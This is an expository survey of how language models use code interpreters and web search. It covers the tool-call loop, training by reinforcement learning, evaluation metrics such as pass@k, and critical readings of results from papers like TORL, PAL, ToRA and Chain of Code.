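# Code execution and web search in language-model reasoning: use, training and evaluation

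## How a language model reasons with an interpreter and a search engine

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model answers questions by alternating between writing text and calling outside programs. The two most important are an interpreter, which runs code the model writes (usually Python) and returns the output or an error message, and a search engine, which returns pages and extracts from the web. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok use both, though their makers have not published detailed methods, as Chen, Chen and colleagues noted in *TUMIX* (2025).

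A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the model writes out an intermediate step, it can therefore use that step in working out the next one, a process called chain of thought. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces chain of thought to prompts from 2022 that got models to spell out their steps. Developers trained later "reasoning models" to write long chains without such a prompt.

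### What text alone does badly

Chain of thought helps with many tasks, but exact calculation remains unreliable. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick et al., 2026) tested six models on 10,000 additions each, with 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from one digit to 100. The six included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025. All six lost accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

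Most of the errors had a recognisable cause. In long addition, carries move from right to left, but a model writes the answer from left to right and has to commit to the leading digits first. Many wrong answers contained a carry error in a column that summed to exactly 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors are roughly independent: if a model makes one in each such column with probability p, it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. With a 1% error rate and 40 such columns, the chance of a correct sum is about 67%. Other errors came from misaligning the two numbers, and tokenisation seems to be the cause. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, and GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three.

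Multiplication is harder still. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and the models got between 25% and 61% of them right. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. Larger models can reason their way to the right product, but according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), they use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Doing the same calculation with a line of Python takes a few dozen tokens.

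This is consistent with the research mathematics that language models now produce, including the Navier–Stokes proof that Bolton and colleagues mention in their introduction. Finding a proof is a different task from carrying digits through a long addition, which a pocket calculator does perfectly.

Facts pose a different problem, because a model is used after its training data stops, at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for example, gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and training data up to June 2026. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) illustrate the consequence with two questions in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*. Any capable model can name the international agreement that regulates the trade in conventional arms. But a model whose training ended before 18 November 2025 has no way to work out which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per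 10 grams in New Delhi on that date, because the answer was in one day's market report.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how much accuracy drops on events after a model's knowledge cutoff. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 got 1,422 of 1,825 questions (78%) right about events between January 2020 and April 2024, but only 4.6% right about events from November 2024 onwards, after its cutoff. The other five models they tested on the later events scored between 1.3% and 10.0%.

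A language model may be unable to answer questions about an obscure fact, even an old one on a public web page. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, drew 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each one eight times, in Arabic and in English. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of its answers were right. By that measure, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

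Longer reasoning barely helped models recall facts. Turning on reasoning for the mid-sized Gemma-4-12B raised the share of facts it knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. When models reasoned about facts they did not know, at least 98.8% of the tokens they generated led to a wrong answer. A model that writes for long enough will often multiply correctly, because the method is in its weights and only the execution is unreliable, but a fact missing from its weights has to come from another source.

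### The loop

A language model uses an outside program by writing some text and then a tool call, which is output in an agreed format, such as a block of code or a search query. Generation pauses while other software, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the context. The model then continues writing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines a tool-using system as a model plus a harness. The harness also supplies the prompts and tracks the state of the task. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or hostile program cannot damage anything else.

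Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, give a notation for this that is worth keeping. Call the model's reasoning r, its tool call c and the tool's output o. One attempt at a question then leaves a record, the trajectory:

r1, c1, o1, r2, c2, o2, … , rk, ck, ok

and after the last output comes the final answer. If Q is the question, M the model and I the interpreter, the second round is (r2, c2) = M(Q, r1, c1, o1), followed by o2 = I(c2). Each new piece of reasoning depends on everything before it, tool results included. Li and colleagues had only an interpreter in mind, but nothing in the scheme depends on that, and *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) uses the same three-part step with a search engine and code execution side by side.

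Take a question that needs both. What would it cost, at list price, to have the model Claude Fable 5 read 3,847,216 tokens and write 918,405? The first stretch of reasoning, r1, notes that the answer depends on a price. Anthropic released this model in June 2026 with training data that ends in January, so even Claude Fable 5 could not have learned its own price in training. The call c1 is a search for that price. The output o1 is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, which lists $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. In r2 the model sets up the sum, and c2 is one line of code:

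`print((3847216 * 10 + 918405 * 50) / 1e6)`

The interpreter returns 84.39241 as o2, and the model answers $84.39.

A tool makes one step reliable, but the model can still make mistakes before and after it. In this example, the same page offers a 50% discount for work submitted in batches. If the model had wrongly applied that discount in r2, the interpreter would have returned $42.20 just as precisely. Bie and colleagues found such mistakes even in plain addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than any model without it but still made some errors when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

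Web search can mislead a model when a page it returns is false. Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 short passages about events after its cutoff and told it to rely on its own knowledge if the two conflicted. Its accuracy rose from 4.6% from memory to 86.9% with a true passage, but with a false passage it repeated the planted error 92.0% of the time. They wrote the passages with another model's help and attached no sources, so a real search gives a model more information for judging what it reads. Still, a model that needs to look something up will usually have trouble checking what it finds.

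Implementations differ in ways that affect results. The harness in *TORL* detects a marker that the model writes after a code block, whereas *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) prompts the model to stop once its script is complete. Some sandboxes start fresh at every call, but *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses one that keeps variables and imports, so later code can build on what earlier code computed. When code crashes, Li and colleagues return only the last line of the error message, which they expect will help the model write better code next time. Every harness also needs limits on tool use. Li and colleagues allowed one call per answer by default, while Chen and colleagues allowed five rounds and stopped any program after 60 seconds.

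### Getting a model to do it

The easiest way to get this behaviour is to prompt for it, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt describes the tools and the format of a call, and may include a worked example. Hu and colleagues credit ReAct, a 2022 method, with making the cycle of thought, action and observation the standard form. Prompting works immediately with any new tool, but they find that it is slow, uses many tokens and is brittle on tasks with many steps.

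Training changes the model's weights instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example trajectories, often ones produced by a stronger model. Li and colleagues object that a model trained this way stays within the patterns of tool use in its examples. They propose reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *TORL* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, without labelling where the model should have written code. The usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several attempts at the same problem and scores each against the group's average. Li and colleagues exclude the interpreter's output (the o parts of the trajectory) from the loss, which is called loss masking,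 because otherwise training would push the model to memorise that output.

The need for automatic checking strongly influences which problems people use for training. Li and colleagues removed proofs and questions whose answers were hard to verify, and kept competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics has thousands of such problems, but a short program couldn't grade answers to a question like "why did this reform fail?"

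A third route uses more computation when the model answers, known as test-time compute, without changing the prompt or the weights. The harness runs several attempts at the same question and combines them, for instance by majority vote. The attempts can be repeats of one set-up, or they can come from agents with different instructions and tools, as in Chen and colleagues' *TUMIX*. A developer can use all three routes together, but it is then hard to tell which one produced an improvement.

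### Keeping score

Evaluating repeated attempts requires more than one kind of score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Coverage, the equivalent measure for a group of different agents, is the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly. Agents that tend to fail on the same questions have lower coverage than their individual scores would suggest, so ten copies of one strategy may add little coverage.

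Pass@k and coverage count a question as solved if any sampled answer is correct. A user needs one answer and does not know which is correct, so both metrics overstate a system's practical performance. They are best read as an upper bound on what any method of choosing among those answers could achieve.

This research often uses four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour school competition run by the Mathematical Association of America. Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and there are two papers a year, so the 2024 and 2025 exams together give 60 problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions, some with images, across many subjects, including mathematics,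 engineering and the social sciences. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

The size and format of these tests affect how to interpret their results. On a single year of AIME, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. A blind guess has a one in four chance of being right on GPQA Diamond and a one in a thousand chance on AIME. The usefulness of each tool also depends on the test. A search engine helps little with a new competition problem, while BrowseComp is designed to test searching.

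Chen and colleagues criticized nearly all the methods available in 2025. They wrote that most had the model work entirely in text or entirely in code, and that *TORL* and a similar system, ReTool, trained and tested their models only on mathematics. Another system, SciMaster, used both tools but ran the same hand-designed agent five times. They concluded that no existing method made full use of a model's own reasoning, code and search together. They were introducing a competing method at the time, and the field has since moved on. Evidence is needed to establish whether earlier systems were in fact limited to one tool, one domain or one fixed strategy, and how much any such limits hurt their performance.

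## Judging in advance what an interpreter can add

An interpreter might only make a language model quicker and more accurate on problems it could already solve, or it might let the model solve problems that it would practically never solve in text, however many attempts it had. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give the most general argument for the second view. They offer two proofs, one about what a text-only model would have to guess and one about how much it would have to write, and an experiment on competition mathematics.

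### What a model would have to guess

Lin and Xu start from the support of a model, which is the set of trajectories y that have a nonzero probability p(y|x) given prompt x. This definition is too broad to be much use. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model normally gives every token some positive probability at every step, so its support contains every finite text, including a correct answer to any question that has one. Empirical support includes only trajectories with a probability of at least some threshold ε. If ε is one in a million, it excludes a solution that the model would write once in a billion attempts.

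The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose a question can only be answered with the oracle's output. A model that can call the oracle gets the string in one tool call, while a text-only model has to guess it, with a chance of 2^−m. If the two models are otherwise identical, the probabilities of the same correct trajectory y* are related by

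q_text(y*|x) = p_tool(y*|x) · 2^−m

With 20 bits, the text-only model's chance is about a millionth of that of the model with the tool. With 256 bits, the output length of the hash function SHA-256, the ratio is about 10^−77. If the string is long enough, the trajectory's probability is therefore below ε for the text-only model but still above ε for the model with the tool.

Lin and Xu also need to show that the model with the tool can still produce every solution the text-only model can. They argue that it can, because it can always answer without calling the tool. But this only shows that each text-only solution keeps some positive probability, which could still be below ε. A model that has learned to use code may become less likely to write a good solution in words, and in their own experiment a few problems did become unsolvable.

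A bigger difficulty is that Python's output, unlike a random oracle's, can be worked out by reasoning. A model could in principle compute SHA-256 by hand if it had enough room and made no mistakes, so the argument for an interpreter has to be about the length of the working. The guessing argument fits a search engine better. Lin and Xu extend it to search in an appendix, arguing that a page can contain facts the model has no way to infer, and that the more such information there is, the smaller the chance of reproducing it by luck.

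### What a model would have to write

Suppose a question requires checking every whole number below ten million. In code, the loop is short:

`for i in range(10_000_000): check(i)`

Code that defines the check and runs it on ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and it would take about the same for ten billion. In prose, each check has to be written out. At ten tokens each, ten million checks take 100 million tokens, about 6,100 times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed per answer. They argue that such an enumeration would exceed any feasible context window.

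To make this precise, they count all the tokens in a trajectory, including the prompt and everything sent to and from the tool, and compare the total with a budget B. They group trajectories that carry out the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is feasible if the model can produce at least one of its trajectories within the budget. Their second theorem is that the feasible strategies of a text-only model are a strict subset of those of a model with tools.

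The printed theorem has its quantifiers in the wrong order. As printed, the theorem is that there is a problem size at which text fails for any token budget, which is false because a large enough budget can accommodate any particular size. In the proof, the budget is fixed first, which supports a different claim: for each budget, there is some problem size at which the text no longer fits but the code still does. The size at which text fails therefore grows with the budget. At ten tokens a step, an answer of 16,384 tokens has room for about 1,600 steps, and one of a million tokens has room for 100,000.

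The number of tokens needed to solve a problem with code can also grow with the problem's size. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a single library call can solve. But its million coefficients would use up the token budget if they were in the prompt, with or without an interpreter, so code saves tokens only if the coefficients come from a file or a simple rule. Short code can also take too long to run. A Python loop gets through about ten million simple steps a second, so a loop of 10^15 steps would take about three years, and harnesses often stop a program after a minute or so.

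The theorem is also only about strategies, so a text-only model that can't carry out a program's strategy may still reach the same answer another way. To count the numbers up to ten million that are divisible by 3 or 5, a program can test them all. A text-only model can't carry out that loop, but it can calculate 3,333,333 + 2,000,000 − 666,666 = 4,666,667. This approach doesn't work for counting the values of n up to ten million for which n² + 1 is prime, because nobody knows a formula for that count.

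*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for state space models, which are an alternative to the usual transformer design and have a fixed-size memory. On their own, these models cannot accurately solve any "truly long-form" generation problem, as the paper defines it. With interactive access to the right tools and training data suited to the problem, they can learn to solve any tractable problem at any length. The limitation comes from the model's memory, so a larger token budget would not remove it.

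### How many problems become solvable

These proofs show that some problems need a tool, but not how common such problems are. To find out, Lin and Xu trained the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with access to a Python interpreter. They then sampled up to 256 answers per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection whose answers a program can reliably check. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

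| Test | Pass@1, with code | Pass@1, text only | Pass@256, with code | Pass@256, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

At 256 attempts, the gap between code and text is only two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025, so most of the evidence comes from Omni-MATH-512. On that benchmark, 79 problems (15.4%) were solvable only with code and 9 (1.8%) only without it. Eight attempts with code solved slightly more problems than 256 attempts in text.

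The interpreter also helped with problems that were not mostly computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). The gain was largest at the top of the scale, but the model with code was still about 9 points ahead at pass@256 on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

They also read through the model's answers and found three patterns of code use. In the first, the model reasons its way to a form that a program can handle. One problem asks for how many pairs (m, n), each at most 100, there is a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b that fits in a circle of radius a + b. Writing x for a/(a + b), the model derived the condition

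m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

and wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program returned 940, which is correct. In the second pattern, the model uses code to explore. Looking for the largest constant with a certain property, it guessed √3 from a symmetrical case, computed the roots of several other polynomials to test the guess, and then turned to an algebraic argument. The third pattern is plain calculation, such as finding a triangle's perimeter once the model has worked out the coordinates.

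Lin and Xu believe that the first two patterns would take a text-only model too many tokens. The polygon problem shows why this is hard to establish. The program only checks whether the left side minus π changes sign between x = 0 and x = 1/2, or between 1/2 and 1. By hand, the first check is equivalent to checking whether n is at most 5 with m + n at least 13, or n is at least 7 with m + n at most 12. Counting those pairs and their mirror images takes a few lines of text and gives 910 + 30 = 940.

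A more serious problem is that the comparison may not isolate the effect of tools. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model on the same data, but they seem not to have used it here. Their pass@k chart labels one curve "RL trained" and the text-only one just "Qwen3 8B", and the appendix with the numbers doesn't make clear which text-only model they used. If the label is right, the two models differ in training as well as in tools, and some of the gain could have come from training alone. This matters most for the 9-point gain on abstract problems, where there is least reason to expect code to help.

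The token limit also makes the results harder to interpret. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from, and found that under tight limits most of the change in score came from whether a model finished its answer within the limit. On problems where training had helped in this way at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. A text-only run at that higher limit would show how many of Lin and Xu's 79 problems need code and how many just need a longer answer.

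### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

How much the mismatch in training matters depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model, which researchers have argued about since 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared text-only models before and after reinforcement learning. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on new Omni-MATH problems from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. After three times as much training, pass@1 was 28.3% and pass@256 was 63.9%. With enough attempts, one model could solve 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 afterward, all of them among the original 23.

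Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did widen that range. In a larger set of comparisons, Wu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning led to more losses than gains. For example, ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that its base model had solved.

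We would expect this because when every attempt in a GRPO group fails, no attempt scores better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this obstacle and argues that training needs some external structure before the model can learn from rewards on such problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. Lin and Xu cite an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' paper for a theorem that reinforcement learning cannot take a model outside its base model's support, the set of texts the base model could produce. That set already contains every finite text, so the theorem excludes almost nothing. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts (its pass@256) is about 0.3%. If training raises the success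 rate to one in 100, that chance becomes 92%. Training has only re-weighted what the model could already write, but the problem has become solvable for its users. Wu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of re-weighting, which makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor, can never lower pass@k. The losses they measured must therefore come from how training works in practice.

Another objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped at every k. Guessing is a concern on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers. Random guesses would include the right one within 256 tries 23% of the time, and almost always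 within the 8,192 tries that Wu and colleagues used in some tests. But guessing can't fully explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems (school-level word problems) that it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the crossover in programming tasks, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible.

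Later work has mostly supported a moderate version of Yue and colleagues' claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and its base model solved all of them within 64 samples. The paper also reports that longer training can bring modest improvements in reasoning itself. Yang counted the problems that a trained model solved but its starting model failed in all eight attempts, subtracted the reverse cases, and found a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. The gain was this small even though eight attempts is a low bar for calling a problem unsolvable. However, the largest models in the studies by Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Yang had 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much longer training of much larger models.

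These studies were about text-only reasoning, and Yue and colleagues suggested that interacting with an environment over several turns might be a way past the limit. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool over a small set of paragraphs. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that its base model missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model solved. They call this a substantial expansion, but six changes are very few. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. They also found five gains and one loss on questions needing two independent searches, but there they call the expansion small. Their analysis of how the model changed again pointed to re-weighting.

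The most useful test of what an interpreter adds involves no reinforcement learning. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training, to solve problems with and without Python. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two sets of olympiad problems, the model solved clearly more with Python as the number of attempts grew. With many attempts, the untrained model using Python even overtook the version they had trained to use code, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. This is better evidence than Lin and Xu's that the interpreter itself widens the range of solvable problems, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Reinforcement learning then seems mainly to make those successes more frequent.

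### Where code should help

Code should help most when a question can be answered by a definite procedure with many steps, no convenient shortcut, and inputs that fit in a short program. Examples include searching thousands of cases, simulating a process, solving an equation numerically, and doing a single long multiplication, which a model might manage in text but far less efficiently. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* reports gains in accuracy and efficiency across a varied set of tasks, so the benefit is not confined to competition problems.

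An interpreter should help much less when the hard part comes before the calculation. Bai and colleagues found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only marginal ones in geometry, where a model usually fails by setting up the figure wrongly. Training the model to use code did little to change this. An interpreter without web access also can't supply a missing fact, and running examples can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases, though it may reveal a counterexample or suggest what to prove.

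Code that runs without error is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Bai and colleagues examined 960 answers to AIME problems from their trained model. Of the 615 wrong answers, 36% contained only code that ran without error, while 39% of the correct ones included at least one piece of code that crashed. They suspect that an error-free run often leads the model to stop checking. These counts don't establish that the code caused the wrong answers. But a crash gives the model an error message to work from, while a program that correctly solves the wrong equation returns a number with no sign of the mistake.

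## Answering a question by writing and running a program

The simplest way to use an interpreter is to have the model write one program, run it once, and take the result as the answer. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma et al., 2022) proposed this at almost the same time. Both mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, without changing its weights. The prompt contains a few worked examples, each a question followed by a program that solves it. PAL's examples leave out the final answer, so the model writes the program and stops. The model reads the problem and sets up the calculation, and Python carries it out without returning the result to the model.

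One of the word problems in GSM8K is about a bumper-car rink. The rink has 12 red cars, 2 fewer green cars than red, 3 times as many blue cars as green, and some yellow cars. If there are 75 cars altogether, how many are yellow? In prose, there are 10 green cars and 30 blue ones, which makes 52 with the red ones, so 23 are yellow. As a program:

```
red = 12
green = red - 2
blue = 3 * green
yellow = 75 - red - green - blue
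```

Gao and colleagues also gave Codex a version with 9,318,738 red cars. When Codex reasoned in text, it followed the same steps correctly but got the last subtraction wrong, answering −55,828,829. With the number of red cars changed, the program above returns −46,593,607, the correct result of the subtraction. Running the program removes the arithmetic error, but Python gives no warning that the answer is impossible, since a rink can't have a negative number of yellow cars.

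Running a program also doesn't correct a misreading of the question. If the model had written `green = red + 2`, the original program would have returned 7, a plausible number of yellow cars. Gao and colleagues introduce PAL with a chain of thought that contains this kind of error. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. The model subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, and answers 62 rather than 74. Python would also have returned 62 for 200 − 93 − 39 − 6.

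Most of the remaining errors are of this type. Chen, Ma and colleagues read 198 answers marked wrong on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In 47%, the program used the wrong values, in 33% it did the wrong calculation with the right values, and in 15% it did both. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all.

### Results on GSM8K and GSM-Hard

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so Gao and colleagues built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) later reported the same comparison for two newer models. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

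| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, program | GSM-Hard, text | GSM-Hard, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.6 | 72.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| ChatGPT | 80.8 | 78.6 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 64.7 | 77.6 |

Programs helped much more with large numbers. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues examined, Codex wrote nearly the same reasoning for the easy and hard versions of a question, so the errors were usually in the arithmetic. But GSM-Hard's design also favors programs. For 71% of the questions, Gao and colleagues got the new answer by taking a PAL program that had solved the original question and running it with the larger number. They checked 25 of these programs and found them all correct. Even so, the answer key for the rink question is presumably −46,593,607, so a model that pointed out the contradiction would get no credit.

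Codex's gain on GSM8K came from more than exact arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues cite a baseline in which a calculator corrected the sums in Codex's chain of thought. This raised its score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while having Codex write programs raised it to 71.6%. They attribute the difference to the calculator's rigid setup, which missed many of the sums. Unlike a calculator, a program can also repeat a step or pass an equation to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In their example of 50 repeated additions, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time would get them all right only about 0.5% of the time.

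The way the program is written also affects the score. When Gao and colleagues asked for a single expression instead of several steps, Codex's score fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered the original score to 59.0%, and adding comments to explain the letters raised it to 69.0%. Python ignores names and comments, so they must help the model, because a program written in steps also works as a chain of thought. But the steps weren't enough without the interpreter, and Codex scored 23.2% when it had to predict the result of the program it wrote.

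PAL's advantage on GSM8K shrank to 2.4 percentage points with more test-time compute. With the most common answer from 40 attempts, Codex scored 80.4% using programs and 78.0% using text. Models that were weak at coding did worse with programs, such as the early OpenAI model text-davinci-001, which scored 8.6% with programs and 26.5% with text.

### Reading the output and trying again

A program's result is sometimes only part of an answer. In an example from Chen, Ma and colleagues, a program calculates that two trains leaving at 11 a.m. meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer choices are clock times. Their system passes 2.05 back to the model to convert to 1:03 p.m. They needed this extra step for only one of their eight datasets.

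Later systems routinely returned the program's output to the model, which also lets the model correct itself. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GPT-4 with a Python sandbox on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Allowing one block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over allowing none. With no restriction, the model wrote code in several short pieces, fixed some of its own mistakes, and reached 69.7% accuracy.

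Zhou and colleagues then also asked the model to verify its answer with code. The model labels its check true, false or uncertain, and revises the solution if the label is false. This raised accuracy to 73.5%, whereas asking the model to verify its answer in words gave 69.3%, slightly below its accuracy without verification. The gain from checking with code was 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry. This makes sense if a check helps most when it uses a different method from the original solution, as when a program substitutes a solution back into an equation. If the model has misread the problem, a check based on the same misreading will pass.

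The labels can also guide a vote among several attempts. If n_T, n_U and n_F are the numbers of attempts that gave answer a with each label, its score is

Score(a) = w_T·n_T + w_U·n_U + w_F·n_F

where the weights w are usually largest for "true" and smallest for "false". With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, say, two attempts that passed their checks outvote three that failed. With 16 attempts, accuracy reached 84.3%. Part of that increase would have come from any vote, though Zhou and colleagues found that sensible weights consistently beat an unweighted one. About 96% of the answers labelled true were correct, which makes a passed check far better evidence than a program that merely runs. Some of that is probably because easy problems are also easy to check.

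Gou and colleagues trained open models to alternate between text and code. They had GPT-4 write such solutions, kept about 16,000 that used the tools properly and reached the right answer, and fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama models on these. To add variety to the training data, they sampled 64 more attempts per problem from the trained models, kept the successful ones, and had a 34-billion-parameter model redo some of the failed ones from partway through. The resulting 34-billion-parameter model, ToRA-Code, scored 50.8% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4 using text and 51.8% for GPT-4 using PAL-style programs.

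Llama 2 scored 6.7 points higher when it mixed text and code than when it wrote only a program, and GPT-4 scored 9.8 points higher. The ToRA models averaged only 1.02 tool calls per problem, so most of the benefit must have come from planning in words before a single program and interpreting its output afterwards, rather than from repeated attempts. When Gou and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the 7-billion-parameter model, its score fell by 16.3 points in precalculus but only 0.9 in counting and probability.

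The ToRA paper sorts 100 of the model's failures on MATH by cause. Faulty reasoning caused 38, and misreading diagrams, which MATH supplies as drawing code, caused 21. In another 18, the code still had syntax or runtime errors after the model had tried to fix it.

### Lines that Python cannot run

Some questions combine a simple calculation with a judgement that is hard to program. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write a program that calls undefined functions for these judgements. One example question is how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The model writes a loop that calls `is_fruit(object)` for each item and adds up the quantities of the fruits.

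The harness runs the program line by line and records the variables' new values after each line that Python can execute. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the values so far, and writes what the values should be next. Python then continues with those values. In this case the model classifies the items as fruit or not, Python does the addition, and the answer is 7. The total would be 8 if the model counted a pepper as a fruit, as a botanist would, so the answer still depends on how the model classifies the items.

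Li, Liang and colleagues tested Chain of Code on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. With text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, chain of thought scored 72% and Chain of Code 84%. Python alone scored 48%, because any program with a line it couldn't run counted as a failure. Having the model simulate every line scored 63%. A simpler version, which ran the whole program in Python and had the model simulate all of it if that failed, scored 82%, so switching back and forth within a program added little.

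These results depended heavily on the prompt, which included three solved examples of the same task. In some tasks, every question needs the same program with different inputs, so the examples already contained it, and the model scored close to 100% when Python could run the program. With examples from other tasks, Chain of Code's score fell to 61%, compared with 55% for chain of thought. With a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, both methods scored 47%.

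### Sessions, limits and the sandbox

When a model can run code several times, the developer has to decide whether variables carry over between calls. In a fresh session, each program has to include everything it needs, which uses more tokens but lets anyone rerun it on its own. A persistent session avoids this repetition. *CaveAgent* (2026) tested models in persistent sessions over 40 turns, controlling a smart home or keeping a financial account. Those not already at the top of the scale scored between 81.3% and 98.7%. Models can evidently work this way, but if a model forgets to define a variable in a persistent session, the program may run with an old value instead of crashing.

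OpenAI keeps a persistent session and its files in a container, an isolated environment that expires after 20 minutes without use. According to the company's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *What is the best practice for keeping containers alive?*, the data are then permanently lost. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own copies.

Time limits determine which programs are worth writing. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* gives a limit of 30 seconds, enough for about 300 million simple steps in Python. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long series of tool calls, allows 60 seconds per call and 120 seconds per question, so two timeouts use up the time for a question. After a timeout, the model receives an error message and can look for a faster method.

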